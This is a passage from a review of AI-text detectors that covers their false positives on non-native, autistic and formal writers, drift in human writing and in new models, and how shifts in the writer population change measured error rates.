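Kirichenko also had 803 human texts from before 2022. The classifier's median false positive rate was 6.6% on formal scientific writing, 4.3 percentage points higher than on the other human texts in the same tests. But all the formal texts were scientific papers, so the effects of formality and subject can't be distinguished. No website or archive in the collection supplied both human and machine texts, so a classifier using only a text's source could separate the two kinds perfectly in most of the tests.

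Changing only a document's formatting can reverse a detector's result. Kirichenko removed the bold markers from one machine-written document, leaving all 14,485 characters of the extracted text unchanged. The classifier's probability of AI fell from at least 97% to at most 23% in all six versions tested. The software had treated bold lines as headings and excluded them from the prose it analysed, but it included them once the markers were gone. This was an extreme case among 60 test documents, but it means that moving an essay to a new template could change its score even if the wording stays the same.

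### Posts by autistic writers

Autistic people, many of them native English speakers, have also complained that detectors flag their writing. Chambers and Kelley tested this complaint in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, using 59,947 Reddit posts, at most one per user, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar first-person stories. They ran the posts through OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and counted a post as flagged if the detector labelled it "Fake".

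The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After adjustment for features such as length and perplexity, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. The autism-forum posts were shorter on average, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with posts of more than 300 words, each cut to 300. Among these 33,216 posts, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per 1,000 posts, and the adjusted odds were 50% higher for the autism forums.

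Low perplexity can't explain the difference, because perplexity was about equal in the two groups and slightly higher in the autism forums. Topic might explain it, since the autism forums discuss diagnoses, therapies and routines, and the researchers didn't match posts by subject. They also inferred autism from the choice of forum, which puts some people in the wrong group and probably makes any real gap look smaller. Some posts date from as late as 2024 and may contain AI text, though a detector from 2019 would miss much of it.

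With its labels read as the configuration file lists them, the RoBERTa detector flagged 1.7% of informal human posts overall, which makes its 93% flag rate for human manuscripts even harder to believe.

### First language, proficiency or style

A detector scores only the text, so a writer's first language can affect the score only through the text. Wordvice's edits changed the flag rates of Fast-DetectGPT and MAGE by 6 and 9 points even though the writers were the same, so those detectors can't be responding to non-native authorship itself. First language may still affect features that editing leaves unchanged, such as the order of an argument or the frequent use of certain stock phrases.

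The effect of proficiency is harder to judge because proficient writers make fewer errors, which makes their text easier to predict, but use a wider vocabulary, which makes it harder to predict. Professional editing both corrects errors and widens vocabulary, so it has opposing effects on the score from a detector that relies on predictability.

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov corrected only the grammar of non-native essays. This raised the detector's estimated probability that the essays were AI-written by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for writing by fluent native speakers. Similar edits to already clean newspaper articles had almost no effect, so editing alone didn't cause the increase. With this kind of detector, learners' mistakes seem to make their writing less likely to be flagged as AI.

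In the same paper, with the threshold set to catch 90% of AI text, the detector flagged 8.0% of formal student essays that the paper classes as native writing and 7.1% of scientific papers, but only about 0.1% of scripts from a Cambridge exam for English learners. Smirnov concludes that the harm falls on formal prose and not on non-native English. That conclusion is too general because the result depends heavily on the threshold. One of Smirnov's detectors flagged 46% of the exam scripts when its threshold was set to catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar AI models.

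MAGE's results also don't fit the idea that mistakes protect learners from being flagged. The detector flagged 25.3% of the originals that needed the heaviest editing, compared with 19.2% of all originals, and editing lowered the rate for that group to 9.4%. Weak English apparently makes a flag from MAGE more likely. Fast-DetectGPT flagged the originals that needed heavy editing about as often as the rest (24.8% against 24.9%), and the corrections raised the rate.

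Regularity of style therefore explains the results of probability-based detectors fairly well, and better than first language does. It explains the results of trained classifiers less well, since they can pick up other features of a text. To separate the causes, researchers would need native and non-native writers at several CEFR levels to do the same task, with one version of each essay corrected only for grammar and another only for vocabulary. Nobody has run that experiment on current commercial detectors.

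Even if style is the only cause, detectors could still be unfair to learners. Many learn English from model essays and lists of approved phrases, so a detector that penalises predictable prose would flag them more often for writing the way their teachers taught them.

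## Changes in human writing and in AI models after a detector is trained

Most false positive rates measured so far come from human texts written before ChatGPT's release. Human writing and AI models have both changed since then, and schools and journals use detectors on the newer text.

Many different boundaries could perfectly separate the human and AI texts in a classifier's training data, yet give different results for texts unlike any in that data. Ren and colleagues prove this for the output of new models. If a new model's style falls on the human side of the boundary that a detector has learned, the detector misses that model's text. If people start to write in a way that falls on the AI side, the detector wrongly flags their writing.

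Developers can update a detector for a new AI model fairly quickly by having the model rewrite old human documents and adding the results to the training data. They have no similar way to keep up with changes in human writing, because text from before 2022 is almost certainly human but increasingly out of date, and later text might be AI-generated. Ren and colleagues discussed this problem with prominent detection companies and know of no solution except to pay people to write and make sure they don't use AI. This is expensive, and paid writing differs from other writing.

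Supervised exams such as the GRE still produce verified human text, but only timed answers to set questions. The shortage of verified human text is probably worst for non-native writers, because developers would need new samples at several levels of English. Most public collections of learners' essays that researchers and vendors use for testing predate ChatGPT.

### Abstracts from 2010 to 2020

The shortage of verified text also makes it hard to measure how much false positive rates have risen since 2022. Ren and colleagues therefore ran a simulation on an earlier decade, as if language models had come into wide use just after 2010 and developers could trust only human text from 2010 or before. They trained a small classifier on 2,500 human abstracts posted to the research archive arXiv in 2010 and 2,500 abstracts written by four recent language models, then tested it on human abstracts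 from later years up to 2020. No modern AI text existed in that period, so every abstract the classifier flagged was a false positive.

The classifier's false positive rate rose from 14.1% on human sentences from 2010 to 26.6% on those from 2020. Its scores for AI-written sentences stayed fairly stable over the same years, so the decline in accuracy came from errors on human sentences.

These rates are far higher than those of commercial products, partly because the classifier judged single sentences and the researchers left its threshold at 0.5. The increase in the rates matters more than their level, though some of the increase may reflect changes in arXiv's authors and subjects, as well as in how people write.

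Ren and colleagues also tested a widely used method of prevalence estimation, published in 2024 by the Stanford team behind the TOEFL experiment. It estimates the share of AI text in a whole archive by finding the mixture of known human and known AI word frequencies that best matches the archive. Trained on 2010 data, it labelled 2.3% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-generated and 15.1% of those from 2020, so it would have shown a large increase in AI writing before ChatGPT existed.

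Individual people's writing changes over time, so new authors may not be the only source of drift. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) followed 412 academics, bloggers and journalists, each for at least five years between 2012 and 2024. Three language models wrote a counterpart to each document, matching its topic and length. When the models couldn't see their earlier output, the person's writing changed more in meaning than the model's in 75% to 85% of comparisons, and more in tone and style in 76% to 97%. However, the models' vocabulary varied more from year to year than the people's did. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether these changes lead to false positives, and some of the later human documents may contain AI text.

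### Adapting a detector to unlabelled text

Ren and colleagues propose retraining the detector on the text that it has to judge, even though nobody knows which of that text is human. They call this test-time adaptation. To deal with changes in human writing, they proceed as follows:

1. They collect a batch of current text that contains both human and AI writing, without labels.
2. They have language models rewrite abstracts from the same year, which gives them a second set that is certainly AI-generated.
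3. They train a classifier to distinguish the known AI text from the batch. The AI text in the batch tends to get high scores too, because it resembles the known AI text.
4. They estimate how much of the batch is AI-generated from the highest scores, a range in which they assume there is no human text.
5. They set aside that share of the batch, starting from the highest score, treat the rest as human and train again. They repeat the last two steps several times.

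Suppose 40% of the known AI sentences and 20% of the sentences in the batch score above some high threshold. If no human sentence scores that high, the batch must be about half AI-generated, because 20% is half of 40%. The researchers would then treat the lower-scoring half of the batch as human in the next round.

They also prove that this kind of learning can work in principle. The proof is easiest to follow in the reverse case, where the known text is human and the batch includes output from a new AI model. Suppose 60% of the batch is human. Among classifiers that label all the known human text as human, the training procedure looks for the one that labels the smallest share of the batch as human. That share can't fall below 60%, because the human part of the batch resembles the known human text. It reaches 60% only if the classifier labels all the AI text correctly, including the new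 model's. Nobody has to know the 60% in advance, but the proof assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can separate human from AI text perfectly.

In the simulation, adaptation removed most of the drift. The table gives the share of human sentences that each method labelled as AI.

| Method | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier, trained on 2010 text | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Prevalence method, trained on 2010 text | 2.3% | 15.1% |
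| Adapted classifier | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Adapted classifier that also uses human text from 2010 | 8.9% | 14.1% |

The second adapted classifier got worse over the decade, presumably because it kept learning from increasingly outdated human text. Ren and colleagues report that the first adapted classifier was worse than the fixed one at catching AI text, and suggest that detectors may need some labelled human writing to perform well overall.

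The test conditions also made adaptation easier. Half of each unlabelled batch was AI-generated, using the same four models and the same prompt as the known AI text. A real archive contains text from many models, prompted in many ways. In the example above, if only 10% of the AI sentences in the batch scored above the threshold, the estimated share would be 12.5% instead of 50%. The missed sentences would then count as human in the next round of training. The estimate could also be too high if some people write like the models. If 4% of the human sentences scored above the threshold, the estimate would rise from 50% to 55%.

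Adapted detectors also pose a practical problem for schools. The result for one essay depends on the other essays in the batch, so the same essay could pass in one class and be flagged in another. Ren and colleagues didn't test how adaptation affects non-native writers. A few learners in a large batch of native writers might benefit little from adaptation, since the classifier would mostly learn what the native writers' own writing looks like.

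### Estimates for 2023 and 2025

Ren and colleagues also trained models on 2020 data and applied them to real abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The estimated increase in AI use was more than three times as large with their fixed classifiers as with the adapted model. Pangram 3.3.2 gave an estimate close to the adapted model's.

The researchers think the lower estimates are closer to the truth, because fixed models misclassified changes in human writing as AI use in the earlier simulation. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much of the 2025 text is AI-generated. The adapted model's estimate could be too low if real authors' AI text differs from the samples the researchers generated. Pangram's similar estimates are some reassurance, since it was trained on far more data by a different method. But it could also miss AI text, especially where authors used a chatbot only to polish a few sentences.

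If Pangram's estimate is right, a large and well-trained detector has so far coped with the drift in abstracts that defeated small ones.

### New AI models

New models arrive every few months, so AI text changes faster than human writing. In Ren and colleagues' tests, fixed classifiers did well on text from the models they were trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 text caught only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy held up better when the training and test text came from different models in Google's Gemini family.

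Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested this over a longer series of models. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. The versions came out between June 2023 and August 2026. For each version, they trained a detector on rewrites by the same company's earlier versions and set its threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

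For 18 of the 20 model versions that had predecessors in the study, detectors trained only on earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The rate for Meta's previous generation, Llama 4, had been 99.2%.

These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the more their word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A company that trained its detector only on new models could therefore stop catching students who still used an old one.

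Newer models are not necessarily harder to detect. In tests of 29 generators, *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one detector did better on more recent models. The most likely reason is that its training data included text from many recent commercial models and few small, old ones. Accuracy seems to depend on how closely a model's text resembles the detector's training data, which can't be judged from the model's release date.

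Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are zero-shot detectors, which need no labelled examples. At the same 1% false positive rate in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every model version, so their accuracy on this kind of text was low even for the older versions.

### Pangram and GPT 5.4

OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on 5 March 2026. Ren and colleagues used it to rewrite 100 human-written abstracts from 2010, then ran the results through Pangram 3.2, the version then in use. Pangram labelled only 34% of the rewrites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. It detected almost all rewrites by older models and labelled all the original abstracts as human. With only 100 abstracts, the true detection rate for GPT 5.4 could be anywhere from about 25% to 44%.

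By contrast, the company reported the day after GPT 5.4's release that Pangram had flagged 1,135 of 1,141 samples from the model (99.5%) without training on its output (Masrour, 2026, *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?*).

Both figures may be correct, because the tests used different kinds of text. Masrour's initial examples were requests for whole new texts, such as a story about a snowy owl in New York. The larger set came from Pangram's system for generating synthetic text, which may also have produced much of the detector's training data. Ren and colleagues asked the model to summarise a human-written abstract, write a new one from the summary and check the grammar. They suggest their prompt and data, or the length of the texts, may explain the difference.

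In May, Pangram (2026) told users that its detector had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released version 3.3 to fix this. The company claimed a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7, but did not say what it had measured. A detection rate can triple only if it starts at a third or less, so the company may have meant that the number of missed texts fell to a third of what it had been. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram did much better on GPT 5.4 abstracts after the update to version 3.3.2 later that month.

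For about ten weeks, then, honest students faced the usual risk of being falsely flagged, while some users of the newest model had a good chance of escaping detection. Schools could not have known this from the 99.5% figure.

The update doesn't seem to have increased false positives for human writers in general. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, report a false positive rate of 0.02% on English academic writing. They also claim fewer false positives on non-native English, but the only such test they list uses the 91 TOEFL essays, on which earlier versions already had no false positives. The company noticed slightly more false positives on human text translated with Google Translate. That could affect people who draft in their first language and then translate it, although the published rate of 0.17% comes from one error in 600 documents.

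The same problem occurred with the next unusual model, Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram 3.3.2 missed most of the model's rewrites but flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. A newer version has since replaced Pangram 3.3.2, and The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reported that Pangram 3 would remain available only until 30 September.

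### The cost of keeping up

Retraining on every new model can increase false positives, depending on how developers do it. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model version, and flagged an abstract if any detector flagged it. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, even though each detector alone was set to flag 1%. The rate would have been about 21% if the detectors' errors had been independent, but the detectors shared some of their false positives.

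A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them. When the researchers instead raised the thresholds of the 23 detectors so that together they flagged about 1% of human abstracts, the detectors missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

An institution that adds a detector for each new model could therefore flag far more honest writers without noticing, because each detector flags few of them when tested alone. Learners would be affected most if their prose resembled the style of several models. The *PNAS* abstracts come with no record of the authors' first languages, so they can't be used to check whether this happens.

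### A limit on every detector

Retraining and adaptation work only while human and AI writing remain different. Ren and colleagues express this difference as the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV runs from 0, when both sources are equally likely to produce any given text, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

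Let $S$ be the set of texts that a detector labels as human. Let $H(S)$ be the share of human writing that falls in this set, and $G(S)$ the share of AI writing that does. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on human text, $H(S)$, and its accuracy on AI text, $1-G(S)$:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{H(S) + 1 - G(S)}{2} = \frac{1 + \big(H(S)-G(S)\big)}{2} \leq \frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

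The last step follows because TV is the largest difference between $H(S)$ and $G(S)$ over all sets $S$. This difference is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so TV also limits how far apart those two rates can be.

| TV | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Highest possible detection rate at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |

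If human and AI writing converged completely, no detector could do better than guessing, however much data its developers had, and estimates of the share of AI-written texts in an archive would fail too. Partial convergence would harm such estimates less than a verdict on one student, because estimates over a large archive can combine weak evidence from many texts.

Scientific abstracts are still far from that kind of convergence. Ren and colleagues' classifiers almost always exceeded 89% balanced accuracy on single sentences when trained on text from the same model. By the formula, the TV for those sentences must have been at least about 0.78. It would normally be higher for whole abstracts, which contain more evidence. Pangram's failure on GPT 5.4 was thus due to where that version drew its boundary, which a later version could correct.

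The limit can also differ between groups. If learners' prose is closer to AI text than native writers' prose is, its total variation distance (TV) from AI text is lower, and even the best possible detector must wrongly flag more of learners' writing or miss more AI text that resembles it. Nobody has measured TV separately for the two groups.

### AI vocabulary in human writing and speech

AI models could come to write more like people, and developers are already training some of them to do so. People could also start to write more like AI by picking up its vocabulary. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) points out that the growing use of a word such as "delve" doesn't by itself show whether people have started using the word themselves or have pasted in a chatbot's sentences.

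Some writers seem to be avoiding words that readers associate with AI. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in about 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and similar words became less common from April 2024, soon after researchers identified them as typical of ChatGPT. "Significant", a much more ordinary word that ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common.

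Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using chatbots but removed the suspicious words. Other researchers had attributed the decline in "delve" to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, slightly too late to have started the decline. Later models could still have prolonged it if they use "delve" less.

They also ran Binoculars on real abstracts from 2018 to 2025 and found no change in the average score. This is weak evidence that human writing hasn't drifted towards AI text, because Binoculars also gave similar scores to abstracts before and after GPT-4o-mini revised them. If its scores barely change after a full AI revision, they are unlikely to reflect a slow change in people's vocabulary.

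The longest record comes from papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 between 2022 and 2024, and reached 1.23 in 2026. Of 17 words that earlier work had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at more than double their earlier rate in 2026.

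Kosch and colleagues also found a broader shift towards longer words and denser prose. They date its start to 2021 or 2022, but the first CHI papers submitted after ChatGPT's release appeared in 2024. They conclude that AI accelerated the change but didn't cause it.

There is limited evidence that writing in CHI papers began to change before authors had access to chatbots. Average word length was 5.3 characters in 2020, 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026, so most of the increase came after chatbots were available. Reading ease, on a scale where lower scores mean harder text, fell by 4.0 points between 2020 and 2023 and by 9.7 between 2023 and 2026. Some of the change may have other causes, because CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and Kosch and colleagues say that changes in who writes the papers are the factor they control least. Still, even a small shift before 2023 would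 mean that some of the drift away from older training data is unrelated to AI.

Speech gives better evidence than writing of what people have absorbed from chatbots, because speakers in an unscripted conversation can't paste in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier had judged spontaneous. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than its comparison. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount.

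"Delve" later fell to 15% below its comparison in the same podcasts, and to 35% below in a sample from all topics. This drop suggests that some people now avoid the word, which supports Geng and Trotta's explanation. If speakers had simply stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use should have returned to its old level rather than falling below it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

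Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This shows that people readily copy a chatbot's words, but the experiment tested only familiar words for everyday things, and only a few minutes after the game.

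People seem to absorb some AI vocabulary while avoiding the words that have become notorious. Single words probably have little effect on detectors. Even at its peak in CHI papers, "delve" appeared about once every 15,600 words, so most student essays would not contain it.

Changes in the use of common words could matter more. Using only words such as "of", "this" and "while", Kosch and colleagues predicted fairly well whether a CHI paper came from before or after 2024, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.864. The same test for papers from before and after 2014 gave 0.581, close to chance. A detector trained on older papers could respond to the same differences. But many of the recent papers presumably contain AI-edited text, so the result doesn't show how much unaided human writing has changed.

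## Changes in who is writing

A detector's overall false positive rate can rise even if the software stays the same and everyone keeps writing exactly as before. All it takes is a change in how much of the text comes from each group. The overall rate is an average of the groups' own rates, weighted by each group's share of the human-written texts:

$$\text{overall FPR} = \sum_{g} s_g \times \text{FPR}_g$$

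Here $s_g$ is the share of human-written texts that come from group $g$, and $\text{FPR}_g$ is that group's false positive rate. In an invented example, the rate is 1% for native writers and 6% for non-native writers. If non-native writers produce 20% of the human-written texts, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.0%. If they produce 50%, it is 3.5%. If a tenth of each group's texts are AI-generated and the detector catches 90% of those, the same shift lowers accuracy from 97.2% to 95.9%. A university that tracked only the overall false positive rate would see it rise by three-quarters and might well blame a software update, although no student's own risk had changed.

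A composition effect like this can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the vendor cut the rates to 0.8% for native writers and 5% for non-native writers while the non-native share rose from 20% to 50%. The overall rate would then be 2.9%, higher than the original 2.0%, even though the rate had fallen for both groups. Recalculating with the old shares gives 1.6%, which is the fair figure to compare with the original 2.0%.

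A detector's overall false-positive rate depends on each group's share of the human-written texts, not its share of the writers. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts by native writers and 6% of those by non-native writers. Each group hands in 1,000 texts, but native writers use AI for 10% of theirs and non-native writers for 40%. That leaves 900 and 600 human-written texts, so the non-native share is 40% and the overall rate is 3.0%. If both groups used AI equally, the overall rate would be 3.5%. In both cases, non-native students who write their own essays face a 6% risk of being wrongly flagged.

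### Writers, AI users and test samples

Three groups are easily confused: the people whose texts a detector checks, the people who use AI to write, and the people whose writing was used to test the detector. Changes in these groups have different effects.

If the mix of people being checked changes, the overall false positive rate changes with it, as in the example of the university.

A change in who uses AI doesn't directly affect any group's false positive rate, because only human-written texts can be false positives. It does affect the detection rate, because people use different models in different ways. Suppose a detector catches 95% of essays that a chatbot wrote outright and 40% of those it only polished, and that both kinds count as AI-generated. If polishing grows from 20% to 50% of AI use, the detection rate falls from 84% to 67.5%, even if the models and the detector stay the same.

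The mix of people in the test sample affects only the published figure. If non-native writers wrote 5% of the human test essays, a company using the invented rates would correctly publish a false positive rate of 1.25%. A college where they write half of the human essays would have a rate of 3.5% with the same software. The company could also improve its figure by testing on fewer non-native writers. The false positive rate of Turnitin's first detector also varied with the sample, and was nearly twice as high on public essay collections as on old student papers.

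### Students at American universities

The number of international students in the United States has recently fallen after a period of growth. In the 2024/25 academic year there were 1,177,766, up 5% on the year before, according to IIE's *United States Hosts 1.2 Million International Students at Colleges and Universities* (2025). The table shows the next year's figures, from Childs's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026).

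| International students | 2025/26 | Change from 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,146,163 | −3% |
| Graduate students | 423,078 | −13% |
| Undergraduates | 356,165 | −0.3% |
| Graduates on Optional Practical Training | 335,785 | +14% |

The 3% fall understates the drop in international students handing in coursework, because the total includes graduates working in the US on Optional Practical Training. Without them, the total fell by about 8%. The decline seems to be continuing. The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports that total international enrolment fell another 9% in the 2026/27 academic year, based on responses from 809 institutions.

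This hardly affects the overall national false positive rate, because international students make up only about 6% of students in the United States. If they were all non-native writers and everyone else was a native writer, the invented rates would give an overall rate of 1.3%, and losing a tenth of the international students would lower it by 0.03 percentage points.

A single programme could see a larger effect. The number of international master's students fell by 22% in 2025/26. If a programme of 100 students, 60 of them international, had the same fall, it would be left with about 47 international students out of 87. Its overall false positive rate would drop from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the programme's director might mistake this for an improvement in the detector.

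International status is also a poor proxy for first language. It leaves out immigrants and Americans who grew up speaking another language at home, and it includes English-speaking Canadians. The mix of nationalities can also change quickly. Childs reports that the number of Indian graduate students fell by 34% and the number of Chinese graduate students by 5%, which implies that Indians' share of international graduate students fell from about 36% to 28% in one year. Many Indian students have had much of their schooling in English. If detectors flag their writing at a different rate from Chinese students' writing, the average rate for international students would have changed even if the rate for each nationality stayed the same.

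### Authors of research papers

The available figures on research authors cover particular fields and regions, and none record first language. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), East Asia and the Pacific produced 17.3% of AI-related papers on arXiv in 2015 and 26.5% in 2020. North America's share fell from 41.6% in 2017 to 36.3% in 2020. If non-native writers wrote all the East Asia and Pacific papers and native writers wrote all the rest, which is far from true, the invented rates would give an overall false positive rate of 1.9% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2020.

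Astronomy is changing in the same direction. According to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026), the number of authors has recently grown by about 15% a year in China and 14% in India, compared with 4.5% in the United States. At those rates, China would have more astronomy authors than the US in 2029, and India would in 2043. A journal that calibrated its detector on astronomy papers from 2015 would now be using it on a noticeably different group of authors.

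### ChatGPT's users

The population of AI users has changed much faster. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

Early ChatGPT users were mostly men. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2025 study, reports that among users whose names could be classified as masculine or feminine, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, ChatGPT use was also growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* ranks India second to the United States by number of users.

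ChatGPT users are getting older too, although young adults still send a large share of messages. OpenAI's August figures show that the share sent by people over 35 is growing in nearly every country, and that it rose by more than 10 percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. Quartz reported that more than 46% of users with a college degree used ChatGPT for work, compared with 37% of those without one.

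OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly wrote to ChatGPT in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. This doesn't show how many non-native writers use ChatGPT for English texts. Someone who asks for recipes in Portuguese may never submit an English text to anyone, and a Brazilian doctoral student may use ChatGPT only in English.

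These usage logs also miss many of the people schools check. They exclude users under 18, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) explains that they leave out education and enterprise accounts too. A university that gives every student an official account could therefore seem to have less AI use than one where students sign up on their own.

### Help with English

A study that uses a detector to compare AI use by native and non-native writers can count false positives as AI use. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of one group's human-written texts and 6% of the other's, the second group will seem to use more AI even if nobody uses any. Surveys avoid this problem, though they depend on people answering honestly.

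The most useful survey of researchers is *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), which analysed responses from 816 published authors between November 2023 and April 2024. Non-native English speakers used language models for editing significantly more often than native speakers, by about half a step on a scale from "never" to "very frequently". The two groups did not differ significantly in other uses, including having a model write text directly. The abstract describes non-native speakers as heavier users in general, but the detailed results support this only for editing.

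Liao and colleagues emailed 107,346 authors, and fewer than 1% ended up in the analysis. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. That bias could easily exaggerate how many researchers use AI, but it would distort the comparison between language groups only if it affected one group more than the other.

*Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar difference among students. In a survey of about 360, non-native speakers used generative AI significantly more than native speakers. First language by itself accounted for about 12% of the variation in use. The difference remained after adjustment for other characteristics, including year of study and whether students were Asian.

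Surveys also show differences in AI use by region and career stage. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) summarises a survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which 77% of those in China, 65% in Africa, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America had used AI for peer review. Language is unlikely to be the only reason, since many African researchers work in English. Career stage may also contribute, since countries where research is growing quickly probably have more newcomers. In Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), about 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience reported frequent AI use for finding information and editing papers, compared with 34% of those with at least 20 years' experience.

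Authors' disclosures support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) found AI statements in only 51 of 2,046 papers, and 42 of the 51 came from countries where English isn't the native language. Four of those 42, from China, Hungary and Qatar, declared that the authors had not used AI, so 38 of the 47 papers that disclosed AI use came from such countries. Without knowing how many of the 2,046 papers came from these countries, we can't tell whether their authors disclosed AI use unusually often. These authors may also be more willing to admit using AI, particularly if they see editing help as nothing to hide.

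*Patterns and Purposes* (2025) analyses similar declarations across journals. It reports that both native and non-native speakers most often used AI to make their text more readable. Only non-native speakers reported using it for translation.

Estimates based on the text itself cover far more papers. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used the Stanford team's prevalence method to analyse more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. After adjustment for other factors, the average increase was 2 percentage points larger in the non-English-speaking countries.

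Liu and colleagues also followed scientists who published both before and after ChatGPT's release, and again found larger increases in non-English-speaking countries. The difference therefore doesn't come only from new authors. Comparing each group with its own earlier level removes any error that stays constant, but not error from changes in human writing over time, which made the same method overestimate AI use in the arXiv simulation.

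*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) relies on a classifier and has a similar weakness. Its estimates of LLM use by native and non-native authors are both near zero before ChatGPT, but only after correcting for baseline classification error. The estimate for non-native authors later overtook the one for native authors.

The surveys make it fairly likely that non-native writers use AI more than native writers do for help with their English. There is much weaker evidence that they more often have AI write the whole text. Teachers and editors should distinguish between these uses, because rules that forbid having AI write the whole text often allow using it for help with English.

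### Changes within a group

A group's own false positive rate may also rise or fall as its members' English improves. On the ICNALE essays, the implied rate for Binoculars was about 2% for A2 learners and 8% for B2 learners, so a class that improved from A2 to B2 might be flagged four times as often. But MAGE flagged non-native writers' documents less than half as often after professional editing.

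The false positive rate can change even if nobody's unaided writing changes. Suppose a class has equal numbers of A2 and B2 learners, who all write their own essays. At those rates, Binoculars would flag 5% of the essays. If half of the A2 learners then start using a chatbot to write theirs, the remaining human-written essays come mostly from B2 learners, and the rate rises to 6%. A study that records only the label "non-native" would miss this composition effect.

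AI polishing has affected some non-native groups more than others. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) reports that the English in abstracts improved significantly after ChatGPT's release among authors whose first language is Latin or Ural-Altaic (a group that traditionally includes Finnish and Turkish), but not among speakers of Germanic or other Indo-European languages. Pooling all these authors as "non-native" would obscure this difference.

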